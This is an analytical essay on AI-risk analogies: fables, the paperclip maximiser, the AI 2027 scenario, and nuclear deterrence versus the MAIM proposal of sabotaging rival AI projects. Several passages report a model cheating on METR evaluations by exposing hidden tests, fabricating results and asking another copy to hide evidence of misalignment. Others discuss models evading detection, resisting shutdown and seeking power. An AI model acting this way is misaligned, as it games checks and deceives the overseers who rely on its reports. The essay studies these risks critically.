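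Dunn reports a distinction between free-form and operations-analytical scenarios. The writer of a free-form scenario is "an iconoclast, a model breaker, a questioner of assumptions" and may use fantasies or utopias. The writer of an operations-analytical scenario starts from the present and shows, step by step, how a future could plausibly develop. Dunn's example of free-form work is a project at the US Census Bureau in which 120 staff, from secretaries to the director, imagined the bureau in 2000. They came up with a Census University and an ombudsman for people who use census data. Executives and advisers judged the project by whether they agreed with its report, but their agreement doesn't show whether the staff had predicted the future accurately.

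Fables and thought experiments are free-form in this sense, so the fact that their events will never happen is not an objection to them. A step-by-step scenario is more open to criticism because critics can dispute each step. But even such a scenario only has to be plausible. To claim that it is likely, an author needs evidence from outside the story.

### Three wishes

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but can't remember the spell that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves fetch water. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a machine kills his son at work. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then cannot eat.

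The sorcerer's apprentice has no way to stop the broom, the father in "The Monkey's Paw" puts no limits on how his wish is granted, and Midas asks for the wrong thing. Wiener retold the first two stories in his 1960 article on learning machines, and Russell often uses Midas to explain why giving a machine a fixed objective is dangerous.

A developer who remembers these stories may think to ask how to stop a system, which methods to forbid and what the objective leaves out. The stories cannot show how often wishes go wrong, because authors have little reason to write about wishes that work. People who apply the stories to superintelligence tend to leave out the endings, in which the old sorcerer comes home and stops the brooms, and a god lets Midas wash his gift away in a river. The main dispute about superintelligence is whether anyone could still undo the mistake.

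### The paperclip maximiser

In a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. With the premises that he and others later spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, including a pointless one. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
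2. This system wants as many paperclips as possible, so no number is ever enough.
3. Acquiring matter and energy, staying switched on and keeping its present goal would all help it make more.
4. People use matter and energy that it could use, and they might switch it off or change its goal.
5. Nothing in its goal counts against harming them.
6. It is capable enough to overcome their resistance.

It would therefore take what people need to live. The third premise is the subgoal argument that Hinton used in place of the instincts in his tiger analogy.

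Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody would think them worth a planet, not to predict that factory owners would be careless, as some readers assume. A superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, as others object, but Soares argued from human evolution that understanding a purpose does not mean sharing it. The machine does not hate anyone, either. Yudkowsky, who has used the example for about as long as Bostrom, complains that people also misread it as a story in which someone orders paperclips and the machine obeys too well. In his version, nobody asked for anything like paperclips, and training produced the goal by accident. Better instructions would therefore help the factory owner but not Yudkowsky's developers.

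One objection to the paperclip maximizer is that a mind able to outwit humanity would also examine its own goal and see that it was silly. Defenders reply that the machine would need some standard for judging the goal silly, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. This reply works unless there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational being would act on. Some philosophers believe such truths exist, but it would be rash to rely on them for safety.

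The second premise is easier to attack. Existing AI agents mostly get a limited task and stop when they have done it. Bostrom answers that even a system told to make exactly a million paperclips might never be certain of its count, and might go on building better instruments to check. That answer assumes the system maximises its probability of success, however many resources that takes, so it brings back the unlimited goal in another form. The argument also depends heavily on the sixth premise, because a paperclip maximiser that people can easily switch off is only a faulty machine.

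The argument refutes the claim that a very intelligent machine would have to be benevolent, since one coherent counterexample is enough. It does not establish how likely developers are to build a very intelligent machine that is not benevolent. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist, not which ones training tends to produce.

### A future told step by step

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They describe it as one of many possible futures and say their goal is predictive accuracy. The title refers to the year they thought most likely for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

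Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, summarises the plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. AI systems speed up coding and then research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China steals the model's weights, which intensifies the race, and over about a year OpenBrain's systems go from automating coding to superintelligence. Staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain does not slow down, and misaligned systems come to run nearly everything. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, a delay of a few months happens to be long enough to make the American systems safe.

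Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried for some time to write an ending in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but could not find one that seemed realistic. Writing a scenario month by month shows the writer which periods are hard to fill in realistically, which writing a fable does not. However, their difficulty is evidence only of what five people found believable.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. That description fits any scenario whose events have not yet happened. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, says he thinks AI would need many more practical skills for these events to occur, and that inertia in the real world will slow complete social change. His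 criticism is more useful because it identifies particular steps, so people can check it as the dates pass.

### Ten likely steps

Adding a detail to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty such steps, it is about 12 per cent. If the 90 per cent instead applies to each step taken separately, the chance of the whole sequence is at most 90 per cent, which it reaches when the steps always occur together.

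Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people judge a story partly by how well its parts explain each other.

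*AI 2027* was written with this trade-off in mind. Its imaginary systems needed some goal, for example, so the scenario gives them a desire for things that are useful for most other goals, such as power. Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, so by his estimate this detail alone makes the exact story unlikely.

He also describes the opposite mistake of writing down the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the more likely option will write two years in which nothing extraordinary happens, even though the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is about 52 per cent.

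Defenders of a detailed scenario reply that the exact path hardly matters if many paths lead to the same outcome. If ten independent paths each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. This is a good reply when the paths are independent, but paths to an AI catastrophe usually share premises. If all of them require developers to build a misaligned superintelligence, and the chance of that is 20 per cent, then the total chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many paths there are.

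Lifland calls the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything. Most of the doubtful steps in the story come before that point, so the word applies only to what follows them. It also describes loss of control better than extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50 per cent, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources.

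### The authors grade themselves

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the following five years that proved unusually accurate. This gave him and his co-authors on *AI 2027* a reason to expect something from the method. One of them, Scott Alexander, admits some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise he expected in AI propaganda did not happen. The record is impressive, but people remember his forecast, like Szilard's, partly because it was right.

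In February 2026 the group scored the first part of the new scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some of the comparisons were:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
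| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The total depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged over categories instead, which gave the lower figure. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but acknowledged that one long passage described things that were already true when they wrote it.

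The forecasts then moved later, and then earlier again. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

On 5 November METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal research, estimating that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought it likely that an AI that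 a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers would arrive in 2027.

The finding covers one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding also counts against the group's own model, whose most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November. The method's dates have shifted by years within one year, so it deserves less trust than a title with a year in it suggests.

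*AI 2027* has an advantage over the fables because events can prove its predictions wrong. The graded predictions mostly concern benchmarks, money and computing power. A good score on these makes the scenario's account of progress more credible, but it is very little evidence about whether the systems would turn against people, which depends on later steps.

### The wish and the score

The old stories can now be compared with real cases of AI cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.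 In some cases the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
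| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

A model that cheats on a task only partly resembles a genie that grants the letter of a wish. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, and a model that uses one scores well by ignoring the letter of its instructions as well as the intent. The traditional defence against a genie is to word the wish more carefully, and METR thinks that the phrasing of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But wording alone is unlikely to fix a habit of pursuing the score, which probably comes from training.

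The result is good evidence of literal-minded optimisation, in which a system pursues a measure at the expense of the measure's purpose. It does not support the second premise of the paperclip argument, that the goal has no limit, because a model that steals the answer to one coding task has no evident use for more resources afterwards.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so open, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. This reassurance is limited, because METR tested mainly for ability and did not search thoroughly for power-seeking. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Some of the incidents do not fit the analogy of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom. For example, OpenAI told METR of attempts to instruct another copy of the model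 to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR adds that much better behaviour in a future model could be a bad sign, if the model has merely learned to avoid detection.

A more direct test would be to offer agents computing power or access that they don't need for their task, including after they have passed. If they regularly took it, that would give the second and third premises some of the support they now lack.

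### Frankenstein, HAL and Skynet

Many of the images in this debate are older than the technology. *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, a 2018 study published by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found that AI stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human-like body and to swing between utopia and catastrophe. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so it is best read as a history of how people imagined AI before they could talk to such a system.

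The original stories are often more interesting than the warnings drawn from them. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature turns murderous only after his maker abandons him and everyone else drives him away. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise against their owners, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Both stories are about mistreatment at least as much as technology. The second *Terminator* film (1991) includes robot assassins to give its heroes something to fight, but its defence network, Skynet, attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off, which is close to Bostrom's fourth premise.

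HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best match for current worries about AI. It has no body beyond the ship, and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel it breaks down because its orders to report accurately conflict with orders to keep the mission's purpose secret. Yet a single astronaut shuts it down with a screwdriver. Writers generally need a machine that people can understand and almost beat, so the number of films about machine rebellion doesn't indicate how likely a rebellion is.

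An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation notes that people in the AI industry, journalists and policymakers often cite such stories, including Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Those who cite the laws as a model for regulation overlook that in many of Asimov's plots, the laws lead to results nobody intended. The essay also contrasts Western fears with friendlier robots in Japan and a more hopeful view of AI in China. It offers little evidence for such broad claims, but they are a useful reminder that other stories were available. The essay also quotes Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about "machines of loving grace", which gave Amodei the title for his 2024 essay on what AI could do for people.

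Developers also train language models on these stories. The role-play account suggests that a model behaves partly by continuing a familiar character. If so, a model facing shutdown may draw on characters such as HAL and Skynet, which resist being shut down, because the stories contain far fewer machines that accept it.

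## Nuclear deterrence as a model for rival AI projects

Dunn's example of a fantasy analogy is defence against nuclear attack, a subject that governments have taken seriously. Dunn cites *On Thermonuclear War* by Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who reasoned in detail about wars that nobody had fought. One of Kahn's tables estimates how long the economy would take to recover, from one year after 2 million American deaths to 100 years after 160 million. His evidence came from Hiroshima, Nagasaki, weapons tests and the conventional bombing of cities, and none of it showed how two governments would behave during a nuclear exchange. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, reportedly told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

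Kahn thought that refusing to think about nuclear war would not prevent it. He also argued that a country that lost 2 million people would be much better off than one that lost 160 million, so governments had reason to plan how to limit the deaths. Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that this kind of analysis was false science. He thought the game theory and cost tables looked rigorous, but the conclusions came from political assumptions that the mathematics could not test, such as that both governments would calculate coolly in a crisis.

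An example in Dunn's textbook supports Green's case, although Dunn uses it for another purpose. In 1945 a technical analyst could have compared five ways of forcing Japan to surrender and chosen the atomic bomb as the most efficient. But officials had spent 2 billion dollars on the bomb without congressional approval and wanted something to show for it, and Harry Truman, who had just become president, wanted to appear decisive. A theory based only on technical reasoning may predict this decision correctly for the wrong reason, and then fail to predict the next one.

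Nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes. Deterrence theory predicts this, but luck or a lack of anything worth fighting over on that scale would produce the same record. Anyone who models a deterrence theory for AI on the nuclear one is therefore applying an uncertain explanation for the absence of nuclear war to a technology that does not exist yet.

### What mutual assured destruction needs

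Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a situation in which each of two nuclear powers could still destroy the other after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. It depends on four conditions. First, enough weapons must survive the attack. If it destroys 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 can still destroy dozens of cities. Second, the victim must know who attacked, which is usually possible because radar and satellites can track a missile from its launch. Third, both sides must know which act is forbidden, and it is hard to mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. Fourth, the threat must be believable, which is the hardest condition to meet because a government whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying someone else's.

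MAD also requires both sides' cities to stay vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and because every state expects this, none would try.

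Suppose the United States gets close to superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it may soon have weapons that cancel China's nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating all of its submarines. Either way, China's survival is at stake, so China has reason to act before the project is finished. The same reasoning applies to the United States if China is ahead.

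Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of possible responses to a rival's AI project. It starts with spies reading the developer's messages, followed by saboteurs secretly corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Then come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data centre, and threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles will probably be unnecessary, and they doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it. Building underground can take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it does not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

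"Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as the situation great powers are already in, because each can sabotage the others' projects now. It recommends that governments make this situation safer by explaining the escalation ladder to each other, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. It also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The aim is to give states some years to develop better ways of checking on each other.

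*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the alternatives to deterrence are worse. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that others had stopped. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and invite an attack.

### Where the conditions carry over

The table compares the two theories on the four conditions.

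| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Forces that survive | Enough weapons to strike back | Enough spies, hackers and missiles to reach the rival's project |
| A known attacker | Radar and satellites track the missile | A sabotaged training run may look like a software bug |
| A clear forbidden act | Using a nuclear weapon | Starting fully automated AI research |
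| A believable threat | Pointless to carry out, but ruinous | Cheap to carry out at first, but may only cause delay |

Data centres resemble cities under mutual assured destruction (MAD) because they must stay exposed to attack for deterrence to work. But a city can't interfere with the missiles aimed at it, whereas a very capable AI could help its owner find spies and fix the software flaws that hackers exploit. The threat of sabotage is therefore strongest before a project succeeds and may be ineffective afterwards, while the threat from nuclear-armed submarines doesn't expire in this way.

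In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that MAIM does not require knowing who the attacker is. This is partly right, because a developer who expects a training run to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure. But they also want states to use early sabotage to communicate growing alarm, and a developer who mistakes the sabotage for a bug will not recognize it as a warning.

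Attribution also matters to whoever has to respond. In an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, people playing senior American officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and most needed to know who was responsible. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. In a tense period, a government could spend such a week preparing to punish the wrong country.

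### Preventive attacks as the closer precedent

MAD discourages the use of a weapon by threatening retaliation, while MAIM discourages acquisition by threatening sabotage. Strategists call the first deterrence by punishment, because a state would expect to regret succeeding, and the second deterrence by denial, because it would expect to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as preemption, compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid.

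In Dunn's terms, their answer replaces a fantasy analogy with a direct one, which critics can check against the historical record. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid had triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

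Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute, puts the damage at only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges the worm could have hit. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that the bombing had set the programme back by one to two years. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors who had been monitoring the programme.

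These attacks delayed the programmes, but they are also cases where deterrence failed, since Iran continued for years under an open threat of attack. The list is biased, however, because it omits governments that never started a programme for fear of attack. It is therefore better evidence about what happens after sabotage than about how often the threat of sabotage works.

A more serious difference is that neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. Under MAIM, the United States and China would disclose their AI sites for nearly the opposite reason,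 so that each knows what to hit and what to spare. The two countries might well accept risks over superintelligence that they would not accept over a reactor, but the closest precedents for such an attack all involve much weaker targets.

### How likely sabotage has to be

A small calculation shows why the difference between punishment and denial matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a state gains *V* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if a rival stops it, and that the chance of being detected and stopped is *p*. Its expected gain from trying is

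(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

If it gets nothing by refraining, it is deterred when this is negative, which means when *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). With *V* = 100, the thresholds are:

| Loss if stopped (*L*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A loss of 10,000 represents nuclear retaliation, which can deter a state even when it is unlikely. A loss of 20 represents a wrecked training run and some broken chips. The threat of losing so little deters a state only if it is fairly sure it will be stopped.

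In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise an objection that pushes the threshold even higher. They point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its own AI programme loses essentially what it would lose in a MAIM attack, which is the programme itself. In the formula, *L* is what a state would lose in an attack beyond what it would lose by refraining. If *L* is close to zero, only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

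Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to continue would have to pay for expensive protection and would face worse attacks as its rivals climbed the ladder. Both would raise *L*. But the upper rungs include attacks on things other than AI, and MIRI notes that threatening these brings back deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war. A state following the proposal can therefore strengthen its fairly safe but weak threats only by making them more dangerous.

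The formula also assumes that a stopped project stays stopped, but developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without ending it. If a project needs one undisturbed year, and rivals have an independent 80 per cent chance of disrupting it each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting that year within five years. If the yearly chance of disruption is 95 per cent, the project still has a 23 per cent chance. Sabotage also becomes harder as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because the targets become smaller and easier to hide.

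MIRI's author adds that in the AI war games he has encountered, sabotage has regularly slowed both sides but never halted AI development. This is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in other such games, but it describes an outcome missing from both the proposal and the simplest criticisms of it, in which the two powers sabotage each other indefinitely and both continue developing AI.

### What a rival can see

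Hendrycks and his co-authors draw their clearest red line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI thinks this is far too late, because a state that waited for it would have almost no time to respond. The line is also easy to approach in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For example, Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and that share is rising. This is short of full automation, and the proposal doesn't specify a lower share at which a rival should act.

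Writers disagree about how much time a rival would have for sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

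The power grid example supports the analogy less than its proponents suggest. A vague threat can protect a power grid because everyone notices a blackout, but outsiders would see nothing comparable when a company automates research inside its data centre. A rival would therefore be applying a vague rule to uncertain information.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concentrates on this weakness. Analysts can count data centres in satellite images, but they can't detect a new algorithm that way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them. Nuclear progress was also hard to observe. In September 1949 a CIA report gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first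 Soviet nuclear test, which had taken place three weeks earlier.

Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a secret bid for superintelligence in a given year. An intelligence service detects 90 per cent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no such bid. If each side knows that the other might do this, each has a reason to strike first.

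According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the uncertainty, since governments will spy on each other's AI projects whatever strategists recommend, and some might attack in a panic. But a mistaken alarm is more dangerous when both sides have prepared to act on it. Whether MAIM helps overall depends on whether its proposed inspections begin before the crisis. MIRI calls this part of the plan circular because a state needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but can demand them only by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it.

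MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to see, and a government could act long before anyone was close to superintelligence. But governments would have to forgo much useful AI as well.

### Whether restraint can last

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* calls MAIM demonstrably false because it does not settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This is too sweeping, because every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. It is more useful to ask whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

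The earlier calculation can answer this with one more quantity. Let *F* be the loss that a state expects if it stays behind while its rival races. A state that tries and is stopped suffers *F* as well as *L*, so it refrains only when *p* exceeds

(*V* + *F*)/(*V* + *F* + *L*)

With *V* = 100 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 83 per cent if the rival refrains, since *F* is then 0. If the rival races and *F* is 100, the threshold is 91 per cent. Suppose the actual chance of being stopped is 87 per cent. Each state then does best to match what it expects the other to do, so restraint and racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on those expectations. If the chance were 80 per cent, only racing would be an equilibrium.

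The deterrence model is crude, but it suggests that a rival's reassurances can matter as much as its threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. However, assurances are hard to believe when the winner would gain so much that it no longer had to keep its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will accept serious verification only if they face a penalty for refusing, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

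Frelinger and Mueller draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which would make the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption. Hatz describes a similar idea by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to stay vulnerable, like cities under MAD, while these proposals would protect them, like missile submarines. Nuclear history supports both positions, because MAD needed both exposed cities and protected weapons. Data centres can be compared to either, so the analogy does not show whether states should fortify them.

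Leaving data centres vulnerable also conflicts with another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, which is for developers to guard model weights closely so that terrorists cannot steal them. The weaknesses that let a foreign intelligence service into a company can also let others in, and a company that fixed them all would be much harder to sabotage.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one person's judgement, but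 they are useful because each can be disputed separately. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the first step. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart.

Delaney points out that, even given a 25 per cent chance, whether governments should encourage MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment in the time that sabotage gives them, and how one compares a future shared with China to one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks alignment needs a long pause may accept a risk of missile strikes that would seem absurd to someone who expects alignment to be easy.

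### When the system endangers its owner

Apart from accidents, a nuclear weapon does what its owner intends, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would endanger the state that built it as well as that state's rivals. Leaders who believed this might be deterred without any threat from rivals. Suppose a state counts success as a gain of 100 and losing control of the system as a loss of 10,000. If the chance of losing control is above about 1 per cent, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, and the project is not worth attempting even if no rival would interfere.

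Fear of a rival raises the risk that leaders would accept. If they expect to lose 1,000 by letting the other side win, they would accept a risk of up to about 11 per cent, since (100 + 1,000)/(100 + 10,000) is about 0.11. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials might reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be defeat. They compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By their account, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million.

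The danger of misalignment therefore affects who needs to be deterred and how. Leaders who believe in the danger mainly need assurance that their rivals are also being held back, which mutual sabotage could partly provide. Leaders who doubt it would have to be deterred by an outside threat or persuaded by better evidence. In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions, so the government would also have to be able to stop its own developers, who may judge the risk differently.

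The same danger gives more countries a motive for sabotage. Under the original argument, an ally of the United States might welcome American superintelligence, but Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have reason for grave concern if they thought the system might escape control. This makes a threat of sabotage more believable, because the saboteur would be protecting itself from extinction, not just a loss of influence. It also increases the number of governments whose mistakes could start a conflict.

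An older proposal fits this danger better than MAIM does. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The threat would enforce a fixed limit on computing power that states had already agreed to. That would solve much of the problem of the red line, but only if the great powers signed, and members would still have to risk war with any nuclear power that refused.

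### What would settle the dispute

The absence of superintelligence would not show that MAIM works, just as the absence of nuclear war does not prove that nuclear deterrence works. Slow research could explain the absence of superintelligence equally well. Testing MAIM's separate claims would provide better evidence.

Developers could measure how long sabotage would delay a project by letting a trusted team attack a real training run without warning the engineers. If the engineers usually detect the damage and recover within days, deterrence by denial is much weaker than its supporters think. The supporters have a better case if the attacks spoil months of work and leave the engineers unsure whether they can trust the model. Intelligence agencies could test observability by estimating the abilities of unreleased models at domestic companies, using only methods that would work abroad, and comparing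 the estimates with the companies' own measurements.

Leaders' beliefs are harder to measure, but their spending gives some indication. If great powers expected sabotage, they would probably be hardening their largest AI projects, moving them or negotiating about them. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states, apart from imposing export controls, were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. If MAIM is the default, the behavior of China and the United States should increasingly reflect it as automation advances. The dialogue they announced in September 2026 fits the theory if they agreed to it out of fear of sabotage, but fear of accidents would also explain it. An agreement on which AI projects neither side will attack, similar to the lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange, would be clearer evidence that both take the threat seriously.

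## Whether analogies change what people think and what governments do

Two governments that discuss AI in terms of arms races and deterrence might become more hostile because of that language, or they might equally have chosen it because they already saw each other as rivals. The same doubt applies to every analogy for AI. It matters because an analogy that only expresses what people already believe deserves less attention than one that changes their minds.

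*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race frame leads governments to weaken or postpone rules at home and to cooperate only cautiously abroad, although they all say they support "responsible AI". In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra and Henriksen (2026) argue more broadly that the metaphors people use for AI in education shape what they see, miss and build.

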